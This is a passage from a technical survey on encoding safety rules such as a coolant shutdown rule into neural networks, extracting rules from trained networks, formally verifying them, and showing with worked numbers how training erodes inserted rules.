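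With H = 4, the shutdown unit's activation slowly drifts upward while the plant runs normally, when it should stay near 0. The unit feeds part of its activation back to itself at every step, so the activation rises from 0.12 after one reading to 0.32 after ten and 0.44 after a hundred. With H = 8, it stays at about 0.02 however long the plant runs. Testing the H = 4 network on short sequences would not reveal the drift.

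Recurrent networks that learn automata from examples can perform worse on long sequences. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing deterministic finite-state automata in recurrent neural networks*, attribute this to unstable internal representations of the states. In their 1994 report, they prove that the network they construct accepts the same sequences as the automaton it encodes. For some extreme automata, however, the weights must be larger when there are more states.

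The encoding uses only a small subset of the network's weights, so the rest remain free for learning. According to Elsarrar's summary, the 1993 method requires more units than the automaton has states. Giles and Omlin expected a higher rule strength to shorten training, but a very strong rule makes it harder for the network to adjust if the rule is only partly correct.

### From boxes to midpoints

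Elsarrar's method inserts rules into a dynamic cell structure network. Each neuron is a point in the space of possible inputs and has a stored output. For any new input, the network finds the nearest neuron and gives that neuron's output. Each neuron therefore determines the output for a region of inputs, called its cell. Without inserted rules, the network starts with two random points, and training moves them and adds more.

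In this method, each rule gives an allowed range for every input, and together the ranges form a box (a rectangle if there are two inputs). Elsarrar places a starting neuron at the center of the box, using the midpoint of each range, and stores the rule's conclusion as the neuron's output. This is quick and needs no weight formulas, but it discards the widths of the ranges.

Suppose a plant has a single temperature input, and one rule orders the controller to keep heating from 20 to 180 °C while another orders a shutdown from 180 to 400 °C. The midpoints of these ranges are 100 and 290 °C. The network switches outputs halfway between the midpoints, at 195 °C, instead of at the 180 °C limit. It therefore keeps heating between 180 and 195 °C, where the rule requires a shutdown.

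Extending the shutdown rule makes this worse. If an engineer extends it to 500 °C, its midpoint moves to 340 °C and the switch to 220 °C. The rule now covers more temperatures, but the network triggers the shutdown later. A shutdown rule that applies only from 280 to 300 °C would produce the same starting neuron as the original rule.

Elsarrar's own rules have this problem. They come from an expert on mortality in US counties and use four measures, which are religious adherence, violent crime, the percentage of housing that is occupied and the percentage of adults without health insurance. The rule for high mortality has these ranges:

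| Measure | Range | Midpoint | Example county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious adherence | 0 to 38.71 | 19.36 | 38 |
| Violent crime | 3.29 to 21.52 | 12.41 | 4 |
| Occupied housing | 0 to 79.6 | 39.8 | 79 |
| Uninsured adults | 17.7 to 38 | 27.85 | 18 |

The example county is invented, but its values lie within all four ranges, so the rule assigns it high mortality. The county is about 45 from that rule's midpoint but only about 14.5 from the midpoint of the rule for average mortality. The network therefore classifies it as average, violating the inserted rule even before training.

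Most of the distance in this example comes from the housing measure because it has a wide range. A measure in dollars could outweigh all the others for the same reason. Elsarrar converted the variables to a range of roughly 0 to 100 after finding that mixed scales caused problems. This makes the distances more meaningful but doesn't restore the widths.

Elsarrar also drew the cells of a network trained on flower data next to cells built from the midpoints of rules extracted from such a network, and described them as similar but not identical. This may be good enough for identifying flower species, since training adjusts the neurons anyway. For a hazard rule, engineers could place extra neurons in pairs on either side of the threshold, such as at 170 and 190 °C to put the switch at 180 °C. But with many inputs, a box has many sides, and each side would need its own pairs.

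### Adding modules or predicting the weights

*A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) lists several other forms of knowledge that researchers had already translated into networks, including fuzzy rules, rules with certainty factors and mathematical equations. It names rules with variables as an open problem. KBANN can't process a rule such as "if two flow meters on the same pipe give different readings, shut down" unless somebody lists the possible pairs of readings as separate conditions.

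*KINS* (Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini, 2022) uses a more expressive language, Datalog, in which a rule can compare inputs directly. The method leaves the original network in place and adds a small module for each rule. The module receives the same inputs as the network and computes the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the rule's conditions hold. It computes "and" as the minimum of the values, "or" as the maximum, and "not" as one minus the value. For example, the condition that two meters disagree holds to the degree that their readings differ.

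For the coolant rule, the module computes the minimum of "temperature high" and one minus "coolant flowing". With true-or-false inputs, it outputs exactly 1 for a hot vessel without coolant and exactly 0 otherwise, so it has none of the shortfalls that occur in KBANN.

Comparisons with a threshold are less exact. Suppose temperatures from 0 to 400 °C are scaled to inputs from 0 to 1, so a threshold of 180 °C becomes 0.45. KINS translates "greater than" as one half plus the input minus the threshold. "Temperature greater than 180 °C" is then true to degree 0.45 at 160 °C and 0.55 at 200 °C, with no sharp change at the threshold.

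"Greater than or equal to" adds the difference to 1 instead, and caps the result at 1. "Temperature at least 180 °C" is therefore true to degree 0.95 at 160 °C, and still to degree 0.55 at 0 °C. The two phrases produce very different modules, though an engineer writing the rule might treat them as interchangeable. Magnini and colleagues note that their translation is one of many possible. For a hazard rule, the simplest remedy is probably to apply the threshold outside the network and supply the result as a true-or-false input.

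A module can evaluate its rule correctly without determining the network's output. The designer may freeze the weights inside the module, but KINS keeps the module's connection to the output trainable because Magnini and colleagues don't assume that a rule holds in every case. Suppose the module's connection to the shutdown unit has a weight of 4, while the rest of the network contributes −5. When the rule applies, the total is −1 and the output is 0.27, so the plant keeps running. This could happen as soon as the module is inserted, since KINS also accepts partly trained networks.

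The PSyKI paper presents a software library for methods of this type. Magnini and colleagues built it because most published methods had no implementation available beyond a proof of concept. The library separates reading a rule from translating it into numbers, so a user can try different translations of the same rule. It also supports methods that leave the network's structure unchanged and act only during training, such as the temporary penalty layer in *A view to a KILL* (Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini, 2022).

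In *Knowledge Injection via ML-based Initialization of Neural Networks* (2021), Hoffmann, Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt replace the translation formulas with a second neural network, which they call a T-Net. It takes an encoded description of the existing knowledge and outputs starting weights for the network that will perform the task. Each handmade formula works for only one form of knowledge and usually determines the layout of the resulting network. A T-Net can produce weights for a layout chosen in advance, though it must be retrained for a different layout.

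One test of the idea used polynomials in two variables instead of if-then rules. After training on 10,000 polynomials, the T-Net predicted weights for networks with 225 hidden units. On 2,500 new polynomials, the resulting networks had an average R² of 0.77. R² measures how much of the variation in one set of values is reproduced by another, and a perfect translation would score 1. The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

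This is a promising starting point for faster training, the method's purpose, but a poor way to insert a hazard rule. An average over many inputs is also weak evidence about the few dangerous ones. A network could reproduce a safety function almost perfectly overall and still be wrong about a hot vessel without coolant.

The older alternative is to generate artificial examples from the existing knowledge and train the network on them first. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the examples have to represent the knowledge fully and that the network then has to learn it. Four examples would cover every case of the coolant rule, but for rules with many continuous measurements, the examples will always leave gaps.

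### What holds before the first training step

The methods give quite different assurances about a network that engineers have just built:

| Method | What engineers can rely on at insertion | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| KBANN | The network classifies every case as the rules do | w must be large enough for the rule set |
| C-IL2P | Each pass gives the same conclusions as the logic program | Margin and weights must satisfy the inequalities |
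| Programmed automaton | The network accepts the same sequences as the automaton, however long they are | The rule strength must be high enough |
| Box to midpoint | An input exactly at a rule's midpoint gets the rule's output | Other inputs inside the box may not |
| KINS | Each module computes the chosen numerical version of its rule | The network's output may not follow the module |
| T-Net | The network roughly resembles the given function on average | No particular input is certain to be right |

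When a rule set is small, engineers can test the network on every combination of inputs instead of relying on a general proof. Twenty true-or-false inputs have about a million combinations, and a computer can compare the network's output with the rules for each one. This would expose the false shutdown with five near misses, for example. Adding ten more inputs multiplies the number of combinations by about a thousand, so the approach soon becomes impractical, and it doesn't work for continuous inputs. A recurrent network is also harder to check because the drift with H = 4 appears only over a long sequence.

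An exact translation of rules into weights also copies the rules' mistakes. Towell and Shavlik's rules for recognizing promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes, identified none of the 53 real promoters in their data, so a network that follows those rules exactly starts out missing all of them. Training on those examples could correct the promoter rules, but with few or no coolant failures on record, engineers have to find errors in the coolant rule before they insert it.

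## How can a trained network be checked for the rule?

Training changes the weights that carry the coolant rule, so the guarantees that came with the translation no longer apply. Engineers can look for the rule by extracting rules from the trained network. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of extraction method. Decompositional methods derive rules from the network's weights and biases, pedagogical methods derive them from its outputs for different inputs, and eclectic methods use both. Engineers who care mainly about one rule can also test directly whether the network obeys it.

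### Subset search

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compare two decompositional methods for KBANN networks. The simpler one, Subset, treats every unit as a rule that is either true or false and looks for combinations of inputs that are certain to turn the unit on. For each unit, it takes three steps:

1. Find sets of positively weighted inputs whose combined weight exceeds the bias.
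2. For each of these sets, find the smallest sets of negatively weighted inputs that would pull the net input back below the bias.
3. Write a rule that turns the unit on when every input in the positive set is on, unless all the inputs in one of the negative sets are on too.

The newly inserted coolant unit has a weight of 4 for high temperature, −4 for coolant flow, and a bias of 2. High temperature alone gives a total of 4, which exceeds the bias. If coolant is also flowing, the total falls to 0, which is below the bias. Subset therefore recovers the inserted rule, "if the temperature is high and coolant is not flowing, shut down".

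Now suppose that training has changed the unit in one of two ways. Version A has weights of 3.1 and −1.0 and a bias of 1.7, and version B has weights of 1.5 and −4 and a bias of 1.9. The unit then gives these outputs:

| Temperature high? | Coolant flowing? | As inserted | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| No | No | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
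| No | Yes | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.003 |

In version A, high temperature exceeds the bias by 1.4, and coolant flow subtracts at most 1.0. Subset extracts "if the temperature is high, shut down". The rule has lost its coolant condition, which causes false alarms but no missed emergencies. In version B, high temperature no longer exceeds the bias, so Subset finds no rule for the unit. The plant never shuts down, even with a hot vessel and no coolant.

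The largest change to any weight is 3.0 in version A and 2.5 in version B, so engineers can't judge the danger by how much the weights have changed. The extracted rules make the difference between the two versions obvious.

Units with more inputs are harder to search because the number of possible sets doubles with every extra input. A unit with 20 inputs has about a million sets, and one with 40 has about a trillion, so programs have to stop early. Towell and Shavlik describe an earlier method that allowed at most four conditions per rule and still produced more than 400 rules for a single output unit. That limit would exclude a hazard rule with five conditions even if the network followed it. Towell and Shavlik limited the number of rules instead, and their version of Subset extracted over 300 for each of two gene-finding problems. If the coolant rule is missing from such a list, engineers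 can't tell whether the network lost the rule or the program stopped before finding it.

Many small weights can also add up. Suppose training leaves the coolant unit's original weights and bias unchanged but gives each of 25 other inputs a weight of −0.1. One of these inputs alone makes almost no difference, but if all 25 are on during an emergency, they lower the net input by 2.5 and the unit stays off. Any 21 of them are enough to keep it off, so a complete subset search would have to list 12,650 exceptions to the coolant rule. Towell and Shavlik attribute most differences between extracted rules and networks to the cumulative effect of such small weights, which the rules leave out.

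### M-of-N rules

Towell and Shavlik's own method, MofN, produces rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". It could express the 12,650 exceptions as a single condition, that fewer than 21 of the 25 inputs are on. The method takes six steps:

1. Group inputs with similar weights, until no two groups are closer than 0.25.
2. Give every input in a group the group's average weight.
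3. Remove groups that seem to make no difference to whether the unit turns on.
4. Retrain the biases while keeping the weights fixed, because the earlier steps may have changed when units turn on.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with a threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weights and threshold with plain M-of-N statements.

For example, suppose a shutdown unit has weights of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 for three thermometers, weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for three other sensors, and a bias of 6. The group averages are 4 and 0.2. The other sensors add at most 0.6, which isn't enough to turn the unit on when only one thermometer reads high, and two high thermometers turn it on without them. MofN therefore removes these sensors and produces the rule "if at least two of the three thermometers read high, shut down".

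In this case, simple arithmetic shows that the removed inputs can't matter. But the third step also removes groups based on the training examples. The program switches off each group in turn and deletes it if the unit still turns on for exactly the same examples. This makes sense for gene finding, but it can hide the loss of a hazard rule.

Suppose training has added a weight of −3 to the coolant unit from an input that is on whenever pressure is not rising. A hot vessel without coolant then gives a net input 2 above the bias if pressure is rising and 1 below it otherwise. If pressure was rising in every recorded emergency, switching off the new input doesn't change the result for any example in the log, so MofN deletes it. The extracted rule can then be identical to the original coolant rule, even though the network fails to trigger a shutdown when the pressure sensor sticks. Subset works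 from the weights alone, so it would reveal the problem by listing rising pressure as a condition.

Towell and Shavlik found a similar effect when they measured fidelity on the training examples for two gene-finding problems. The MofN rules agreed with the network on 99% of the promoter examples and 93% of the splice-junction examples, which concern the places where cells cut out superfluous DNA, while the Subset rules agreed on 87% and 86%. But on examples that the network got wrong, the MofN rules gave the network's answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. An engineer who reads the rules may therefore get too favorable a picture of the network. These last two figures probably rest on few cases, though, because trained networks make few mistakes on their training examples.

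In all but one variant of some artificial puzzles whose correct rules were known, the MofN rules also became completely correct with fewer training examples than the network needed. The network had learned all its training examples but still misclassified others because of accidental small weights, which MofN had removed. Towell and Shavlik count this as a strength, and it is one if people use the extracted rules instead of the network. But if the network still controls the plant, correct rules can give engineers false confidence in the network.

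Extraction can also show that training has removed part of an inserted rule. The rules that Towell and Shavlik inserted for promoters required two contact sites and a certain twist in the DNA. After training, the extracted rules required only the contact sites. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the twist matters less than biologists had thought. An engineer who found that a hazard rule had disappeared would have to ask whether the training data contradicted the rule or contained no cases that tested it.

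Decompositional methods also depend on assumptions about the network. Both of Towell and Shavlik's methods assume activations are close to 0 or 1. In version A, a hot vessel with coolant gives an activation of 0.60, which extraction treats as fully on. If two hidden units with this activation feed an "and" unit with KBANN's usual weights, that unit outputs only 0.23. The extracted rules would predict a shutdown that the network doesn't trigger.

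The methods also rely on a hidden unit meaning the same thing after training as before. Suppose a unit labeled "coolant is not flowing" combined the flow meter with the state of the pump before training, but now responds to the pump alone. The extracted shutdown rule still reads correctly, but the network misses a blocked pipe. Engineers therefore have to read the rules for the intermediate units too. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable in their networks, but they cite earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general.

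KBANN networks are unusually easy to translate into rules because they start out with labeled units and a few large weights. The computer scientist Sebastian Thrun notes that turning each unit into a rule requires sparse connections and activations near 0 or 1, and that researchers sometimes need special training or architectures to get them. He concludes that the approach doesn't work for arbitrary networks trained with backpropagation. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* applies M-of-N extraction to much deeper convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images. But the units in a deep layer have no labels from inserted rules, so someone has to work out what each condition means.

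### Extracting rules from behavior

Pedagogical methods avoid these assumptions because they use only the network's inputs and outputs. They run the network on many inputs, record its outputs, and train a simpler model to imitate it. *From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) uses a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions such as "is this measurement above 16?". Each path through the tree becomes one if-then rule.

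One network was trained to distinguish malignant from benign breast tumors using 30 measurements, and its tree gave 14 rules. The network was right in 94% of cases and the rules in 89%. For a network that predicts diabetes, the tree gave 31 rules. That network was right in 77% of cases and the rules in 72%. According to the paper, the tree only approximates the network, but the conversion from tree to rules is exact.

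Alsowail and colleagues then looked for rules they could delete. Removing three of the tumor rules raised accuracy from 89% to 92%. This is a sensible way to build a better classifier, and they do use the remaining rules to make predictions in place of the original network. But it is a poor way to check the original network, because a rule that lowers accuracy may accurately describe a mistake the network makes, and that rule would be the most important one for a safety check.

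For the coolant unit, engineers could test all four combinations of its inputs. A controller with many continuous sensors is harder to check, and the result depends on which inputs they try. The plant log, for example, has a million readings, but only 20 show a hot vessel without coolant. If a decision tree fitted to the network's outputs on this log needs at least 50 examples to form a separate branch, it cannot represent the coolant rule, even if the network follows the rule in all 20 cases.

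Engineers can largely avoid this problem by making up inputs. They can feed 10,000 such readings to a copy of the network in a few seconds, which gives the tree plenty of examples for that branch. This only works for hazards they already know about. Elsarrar describes pedagogical methods as typically the fastest, but less likely to recover all the rules a network follows.

### The flight-control network

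The best-known safety application of rule extraction was to an experimental flight control system for a modified NASA F-15 fighter jet. One network was trained in advance and stayed fixed. Another, a dynamic cell structure network, kept learning in flight to adjust to changes in the aircraft's aerodynamics, for example after the failure of an actuator that moves a control surface. With NASA funding, Darrah and colleagues studied whether extracted rules could help verify this adaptive network.

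In such a network, the neuron nearest to an input determines the output. Darrah and colleagues' algorithm groups the training examples by their nearest neuron, then finds the smallest and largest value of each input variable within each group. These limits form a bounding box, and the group's rule assigns the neuron's output to every input inside the box. The algorithm uses both the neurons and the data, so it resembles the eclectic methods.

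Darrah and colleagues first tested the algorithm on the Iris data, a standard set of measurements of 150 flowers from three species. They trained the network on four-fifths of the flowers, compared its answers with those of the extracted rules on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every flower. The rules and the network agreed on 82% of the flowers and disagreed on about 27.

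Darrah and colleagues then extracted rules from networks trained on data from an F-15 simulator. One rule covers speeds between Mach 0.739 and 0.774, altitudes between about 20,271 and 21,234 (presumably in feet), and narrow ranges for two angles of the aircraft. For those conditions, it gives a range for each of four quantities describing how the aircraft responds. They report no agreement figure for these rules. They explain that accuracy is harder to define when the outputs are ranges instead of species, and that they were still looking for a suitable method.

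A bounding box covers only the training examples near a neuron, but the neuron also responds to inputs outside that box. For example, none of the three flight rules that Darrah and colleagues print covers an altitude of 20,268, because one box ends just below it and another starts just above, yet the network still gives an output there. Boxes can also overlap, so two rules can give different answers for the same input. Elsarrar notes that this is less likely when there are more inputs.

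The space beyond the examples matters more for hazards. Suppose a plant log contains temperatures up to 170 °C, and the neuron with the highest temperature has the output "keep heating". The rule extracted from this neuron stops at 170 °C. At 250 °C, no extracted rule applies, but the neuron is still the nearest one, so the network keeps heating. Engineers who read only the rules would find nothing wrong. They should treat a hazardous region without any rules as a warning and test the network there.

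Darrah and colleagues used the flight rules mainly to check ranges, comparing the limits in each rule with the input ranges in the project's requirements documents. Speed and altitude should never reach zero in flight, so a rule whose range includes zero should be examined. They explain that such a rule could appear if somebody started the network with two neurons at zero. This is a hypothetical example, and they don't report finding a violation. They also suggest comparing neighboring rules to see whether the outputs change smoothly from one region to the next.

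This comparison can reveal that a network has learned outside its intended range. It doesn't show that the outputs inside the range are safe, and its result holds only for the moment of extraction, because the network keeps learning. Darrah and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction to track how the network changes.

A later algorithm describes the regions exactly. According to Elsarrar, its rules always agree with the network and can work like a fixed copy of it, but people can't easily understand them. They are hard to read because a single condition can combine several inputs. For example, suppose temperature and pressure are scaled from 0 to 1, and two neurons lie at (0.3, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.6). An input is closer to the second neuron if twice its temperature plus its pressure exceeds 1.5, which is harder to interpret than "the temperature is above 180 °C". With seven inputs, each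 condition can involve all seven, and each neuron needs one condition for every neighbor. Darrah and colleagues had predicted that an exact description might be no easier to understand than the network's own weights.

Exact rules are still useful because a computer can check them. Engineers could use the boxes to see roughly what the network has learned, and the exact rules to test whether it gives the wrong output anywhere in the hazardous region.

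### Why average fidelity is a weak safety measure

Suppose engineers test extracted rules on 10,000 inputs, of which 10 show a hot vessel without coolant. The rules predict a shutdown in all 10 cases, but the network keeps the plant running. If the rules match the network on the other 9,990 inputs, their fidelity is 99.9%, even though they are wrong about the network in every hazardous case.

Engineers can partly fix this by calculating fidelity separately for the hazardous region, where the rules in this example would score 0%. They should also distinguish between the two kinds of error. If the rules predict a shutdown that the network doesn't order, engineers may approve a dangerous controller. The opposite error will lead them to investigate a problem that doesn't exist.

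Fidelity measures only how accurately the extracted rules describe the network, so it can be perfect even when the network is unsafe. In version B of the coolant unit, the network has lost the hazard rule and never orders a shutdown. Subset extracts no shutdown rule, which matches the network's behavior, so the fidelity is 100%.

Engineers need to measure how often the network obeys the inserted rule when the rule's conditions hold. In *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano recommend that researchers report both faithfulness to the network and satisfaction of given constraints alongside accuracy. They reviewed 273 studies that combine symbolic methods with deep learning, including 79 on extraction, and found that the studies evaluate their methods in very different ways, which makes faithfulness figures hard to compare across studies.

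Ten hazardous test cases are too few. A network that fails in 20% of emergencies still has about an 11% chance of passing ten random tests. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, engineers need about 300 random tests in the hazardous region with no failures. Engineers can easily make up that many inputs, but it is harder to choose inputs that resemble real emergencies, including ones with broken sensors.

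### Verifying one stated rule

Formal verification can check every input in the hazardous region rather than just a sample. Engineers state one rule, and a program either finds an input that violates it or proves that none exists. Unlike extraction, this doesn't require a readable description of the whole network.

In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) writes a rule as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), meaning that whenever the input x meets condition φ, the network's output N(x) meets condition ψ. For the coolant rule, φ could be "the temperature is between 180 and 400 °C and coolant is not flowing", and ψ would be "the output orders a shutdown".

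Much of the theory concerns networks with ReLU units, whose output is their net input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a small controller with two such units. Unit A computes the temperature minus 160, and unit B computes the temperature minus 360. When coolant is not flowing, the controller shuts down if

A − 6 × B − 12 > 0

A verifier can split the problem according to which units are on. A is on throughout the hazardous region. Between 180 and 360 °C, B is off, so the expression equals the temperature minus 172. This is positive, so the rule holds. Above 360 °C, B is on, and the expression equals 1,988 minus five times the temperature. It becomes negative above 397.6 °C, so at 400 °C the controller doesn't shut down.

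A hundred random tests would miss this fault about a third of the time, because only about 1% of the temperatures between 180 and 400 °C are above 397.6 °C. The verifier finds it with two calculations and gives the engineers a specific input they can try on the network.

Larger networks are harder to check because they have many more cases. For each combination of on and off units, a verifier only has to solve a set of linear inequalities, which computers can do efficiently. But 30 units have about a billion possible combinations.

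Wurm proves that checking whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete, both for ReLU networks and for networks whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. If a rule is false, there is always short evidence, such as a violating input, that a computer can check quickly, but there may be no short proof that a rule is true. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast for every problem of this kind, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The result covers rules with simple ranges or weighted sums, and M-of-N rules.

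Wurm's proof turns a logic puzzle into a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only if the input solves the puzzle. The rule "the output is always below 1" is then true only if the puzzle has no solution, so anyone who could check every rule quickly could also quickly tell whether any such puzzle has a solution.

This result is about the worst case. A network that controls a heater may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a difficult puzzle, and the proof doesn't set a size limit for the verifiers engineers use. How well these verifiers work depends on how many units can be either on or off within the region being checked. A hazard rule helps because its conditions narrow that region. In the example, A is always on when the vessel is hot, so the verifier has to split only on B. A network with 1,000 units may be manageable if the conditions leave only ten undecided, which gives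 about a thousand cases.

Sometimes no splitting is necessary. In the hazardous region, A is at least 20 and B is at most 40. If B had a weight of −0.1 instead of −6, the expression could never fall below 20 − 4 − 12 = 4, which would prove the rule. With the actual weight of −6, the same calculation gives a lower limit of −232. The rule may still hold, since A and B can't take these values at the same temperature, but the verifier has to examine the cases separately to prove it. If it runs out of time, the engineers don't know whether the rule holds, and they shouldn't treat the lack of a counterexample as a proof.

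Wurm also considers sets of rules. A set is consistent if some network could obey all of its rules, and exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for every input. Checking either property is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in co-NP, for the same three types of rules. Consistency also matters before insertion, because rules that each seem reasonable can conflict. For example, no controller can obey both "if the temperature is high, keep the coolant pump running" and "if the coolant pipe leaks, stop the pump" when the temperature is high and the pipe is leaking.

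Complete lists of rules are mostly impossible for networks with numerical outputs. Wurm proves that a finite set of these rules can fully determine a ReLU network only if the network gives the same output for every input. Otherwise, someone could always alter the outputs slightly in some small region without breaking any rule. A list of rules for the heater setting will therefore always be incomplete. The proof doesn't apply to a yes-or-no decision such as a shutdown, which can have a complete list, although the list may be far too long to read.

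### What engineers need to compare

To find out whether the coolant rule is still in the trained network, engineers have to compare the inserted rule, the rules extracted from the network, and the network's behavior when the vessel is hot and coolant has stopped.

Anyone comparing inserted and extracted rules should look at which cases the rules cover, not how they are worded. An extraction program might split the coolant rule into two shutdown rules, one for rising pressure and one for steady or falling pressure. Neither matches the original, but together they cover the same cases. A list with only the rule for rising pressure would look very similar to the original but miss emergencies in which pressure is steady or falling.

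The engineers then have to test whether the extracted rules describe the network correctly in the hazardous region. Without this test, they could reject a safe network because the search stopped early, or approve a dangerous one because MofN deleted an important input.

Engineers can check whether a trained network has retained an inserted rule by comparing the rule with the network's behavior. They can do this without extracting rules from the network, ideally by formal verification and otherwise by running many tests in the hazardous region. They have to repeat the check whenever the weights change.

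Extraction is still valuable because engineers can verify only the properties they think to specify. A verifier could prove that the controller always triggers a shutdown when the vessel is hot and coolant has stopped, yet the same controller might switch off a working coolant pump during all other shutdowns. An extracted rule linking the shutdown output to the pump could alert the engineers to this problem, and they could then write a hazard rule for it.

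## Do inserted rules survive further learning?

Training can remove an inserted hazard rule even if no training example contradicts it. The coolant unit is small enough that we can show this with exact numbers.

### How ordinary examples wear a rule away

The unit starts with a weight of 4 for high temperature, a weight of −4 for coolant flow, and a bias of 2. Suppose engineers train it only on ordinary readings in which the vessel is hot and coolant is flowing, each labeled "keep running" (a target of 0). They use the cross-entropy error and a learning rate, or step size, of 0.1. The unit already classifies these readings correctly, since its output of 0.12 is close to the target.

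Call the net input minus the bias the unit's total. In an emergency, coolant flow is 0, so its weight drops out:

ordinary total = temperature weight + coolant weight − bias = 4 − 4 − 2 = −2

hazard total = temperature weight − bias = 4 − 2 = 2

With cross-entropy, the error behind each step is the target minus the output. Let p be the output for an ordinary reading. Both inputs are on, so each step lowers both weights by 0.1 × p and raises the bias by the same amount. The ordinary total depends on all three numbers, so it falls by 0.3 × p. The hazard total depends on only two of them, so it falls by 0.2 × p, two thirds as much.

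The unit stops ordering a shutdown when the hazard total drops below 0, which means it has lost 2. By then the ordinary total has lost 3 and stands at −5. The steps get smaller as p shrinks, and treating them as continuous gives their number:

steps = (3 + e^5 − e^2) / 0.3 ≈ 480

| Training steps | Output for an ordinary reading | Output for an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
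| 480 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 2,200 | 0.002 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.12 |

The unit never misclassifies an ordinary reading during this training, and its training error falls at every step, so engineers who watched only that error would think the network was improving. After 480 steps, the weights are 3 and −5 and the bias is 3. Ordinary readings from a cool vessel would make the problem worse, because every "keep running" example raises the bias.

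How long the rule lasts depends on choices that seem to have little to do with safety. It lasts for about 73,000 steps if engineers insert it with w = 8 instead of 4. It lasts for about 38,000 if they use squared error instead of cross-entropy, because squared error barely changes a unit whose output is already close to its target. If they supply an input for *missing* coolant, with two weights of 4 and a bias of 6, the rule lasts for only about 250 steps. In that version the coolant input is off in ordinary readings, so its weight doesn't change, and the hazard total falls as fast as the ordinary one.

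Extra sensors speed up the loss of the rule much more. Suppose the unit also has zero-weight links, of the kind KBANN adds, from 17 other sensors that have an activation of 1 both in ordinary operation and in an emergency. Each step then lowers the ordinary total by 2 × p and the hazard total by 1.9 × p, and the unit loses the rule in fewer than 30 steps. By then its original weights are about 3.9 and −4.1 and its bias is 2.1, so an engineer who checked only these numbers would conclude that the rule was intact. Most of the damage is in the 17 new weights, which are each about −0.1.

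The plant log does contain twenty emergencies. Suppose they are spread evenly through the million readings, and all the other readings show a hot vessel with coolant flowing. For the original two-input unit, the roughly 50,000 readings before the first emergency lower the hazard total by about 5, and one emergency raises it by at most 0.2. After a full pass through the log, the unit's output for an emergency is still only about 0.05. Several more passes would restore the rule, because the ordinary readings change the unit less and less, while each missed emergency still raises the total by nearly the maximum amount.

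Towell and Shavlik end training once every output is within 0.25 of its target on 99% of the examples. The coolant unit meets that condition from the start, so they would have stopped training it before any of this happened. A real controller has other things to learn, however, and the drift continues while it learns them. The condition is also too loose for rare hazards. In a log of a million readings with only twenty emergencies, it allows 10,000 errors, so a network could get every emergency wrong and still meet it.

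Weight decay, a common training aid, can have a similar effect. Towell and Shavlik let all weights decay gently toward zero in their extraction experiments, which makes a network easier to interpret. If decay halved the coolant unit's two weights and left the bias at 2, the hazard total would be 0 again.

### Forgetting without contradiction

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learned behavior when a network trains on new data. Usually, the network learns one task from examples and then a second, and the second round of training changes weights that the first task depends on. An inserted hazard rule is more vulnerable to forgetting than a learned task because the training data may contain no examples of it.

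The coolant unit could fit the ordinary readings without losing the hazard rule. With weights of 7 and −12 and a bias of 3, its hazard total would be 4 and its ordinary total −8, so it would classify both cases with more confidence than before. Training on ordinary readings doesn't produce these values, because only those readings contribute to the error. The quickest way to reduce that error is to lower the temperature weight and raise the bias, and the hazard rule depends on both.

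A network can also lose a rule when new connections bypass it. Towell and Shavlik describe a system by Katz that, like theirs, started from a set of rules mapped into a network. To speed up classification, Katz's system added connections that skipped the intermediate stages. The network quickly stopped resembling its rules, and nobody could read its corrections as new rules. In the plant, a direct link from the pressure sensor to the shutdown unit could override the coolant rule even if the hidden unit that carries the rule stayed unchanged.

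### What training did to the biologists' rules

The Wisconsin DNA experiments are the most thorough published tests of what happens to inserted rules. Training could change any of the promoter rules. In the splice-junction network, however, Towell and Shavlik fixed some units that only encode definitions, such as which letters belong to a chemical family.

The promoter rules rejected all 106 sequences in the data. Half of the sequences were real promoters, so the rules were right half the time. For splice junctions, the rules classified 61% of the sequences correctly, mostly by labeling them "neither". They found 40% of one type of junction and 3% of the other.

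Training improved on both rule sets, and the rules helped most when examples were scarce. On small training sets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's. For promoters, KBANN needed about 15 examples to get within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50 to come close to its own. With all 80 training examples, KBANN's error rate was still about four points lower.

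On the largest splice-junction training set, however, KBANN was about two points behind the ordinary network. Towell and Shavlik suggest that ordinary training may make better use of a large data set, or that the inserted rules may have kept the network from reaching a solution very different from the rules. If the second explanation is right, the rules still influenced the network after more than 2,000 examples.

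Towell and Shavlik also tested networks with KBANN's layout but random starting weights. These did worse on new promoter examples than the networks with inserted weights. They also did a little worse than ordinary networks, though that difference could be chance. This is further evidence that the starting weights still had an effect after training, but it doesn't show that the trained networks still followed the inserted rules. For example, the coolant unit's starting weights still influence it after 480 steps, but it no longer shuts the plant down.

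To see what had happened to the rules themselves, Towell and Shavlik trained a promoter network on all 106 examples and extracted rules from it. They had inserted fourteen rules, and their MofN method returned nine. The four twist rules were among those missing, and the eight rules for the two contact sites had changed to very different degrees:

- One came back with exactly the conditions that the biologists had given it.
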